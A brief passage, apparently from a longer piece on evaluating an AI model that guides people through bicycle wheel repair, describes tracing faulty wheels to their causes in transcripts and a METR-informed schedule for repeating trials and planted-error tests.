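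Once the mechanic has finished, the developer can read the transcript for each faulty wheel to find the cause. The instruction may have been wrong, or the assistant may never have asked about the lever. It may have asked and received a mistaken answer, or received the right answer and ignored it. If most of the faulty wheels come from mistaken answers, the developer needs better checks, and rewriting the instructions would waste time. METR warns that searching hundreds of pages for bad advice is slow. Starting with the transcripts of people whose wheels failed makes the search much shorter.

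A new model can change any of these results. METR counted four major releases during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and suggests running thorough trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each release in between. The same schedule would suit an assistant for physical tasks. The developer can run the planted-error tests overnight whenever the model or its instructions change, and repeat the bicycle trial every six months, or sooner if the test scores change.
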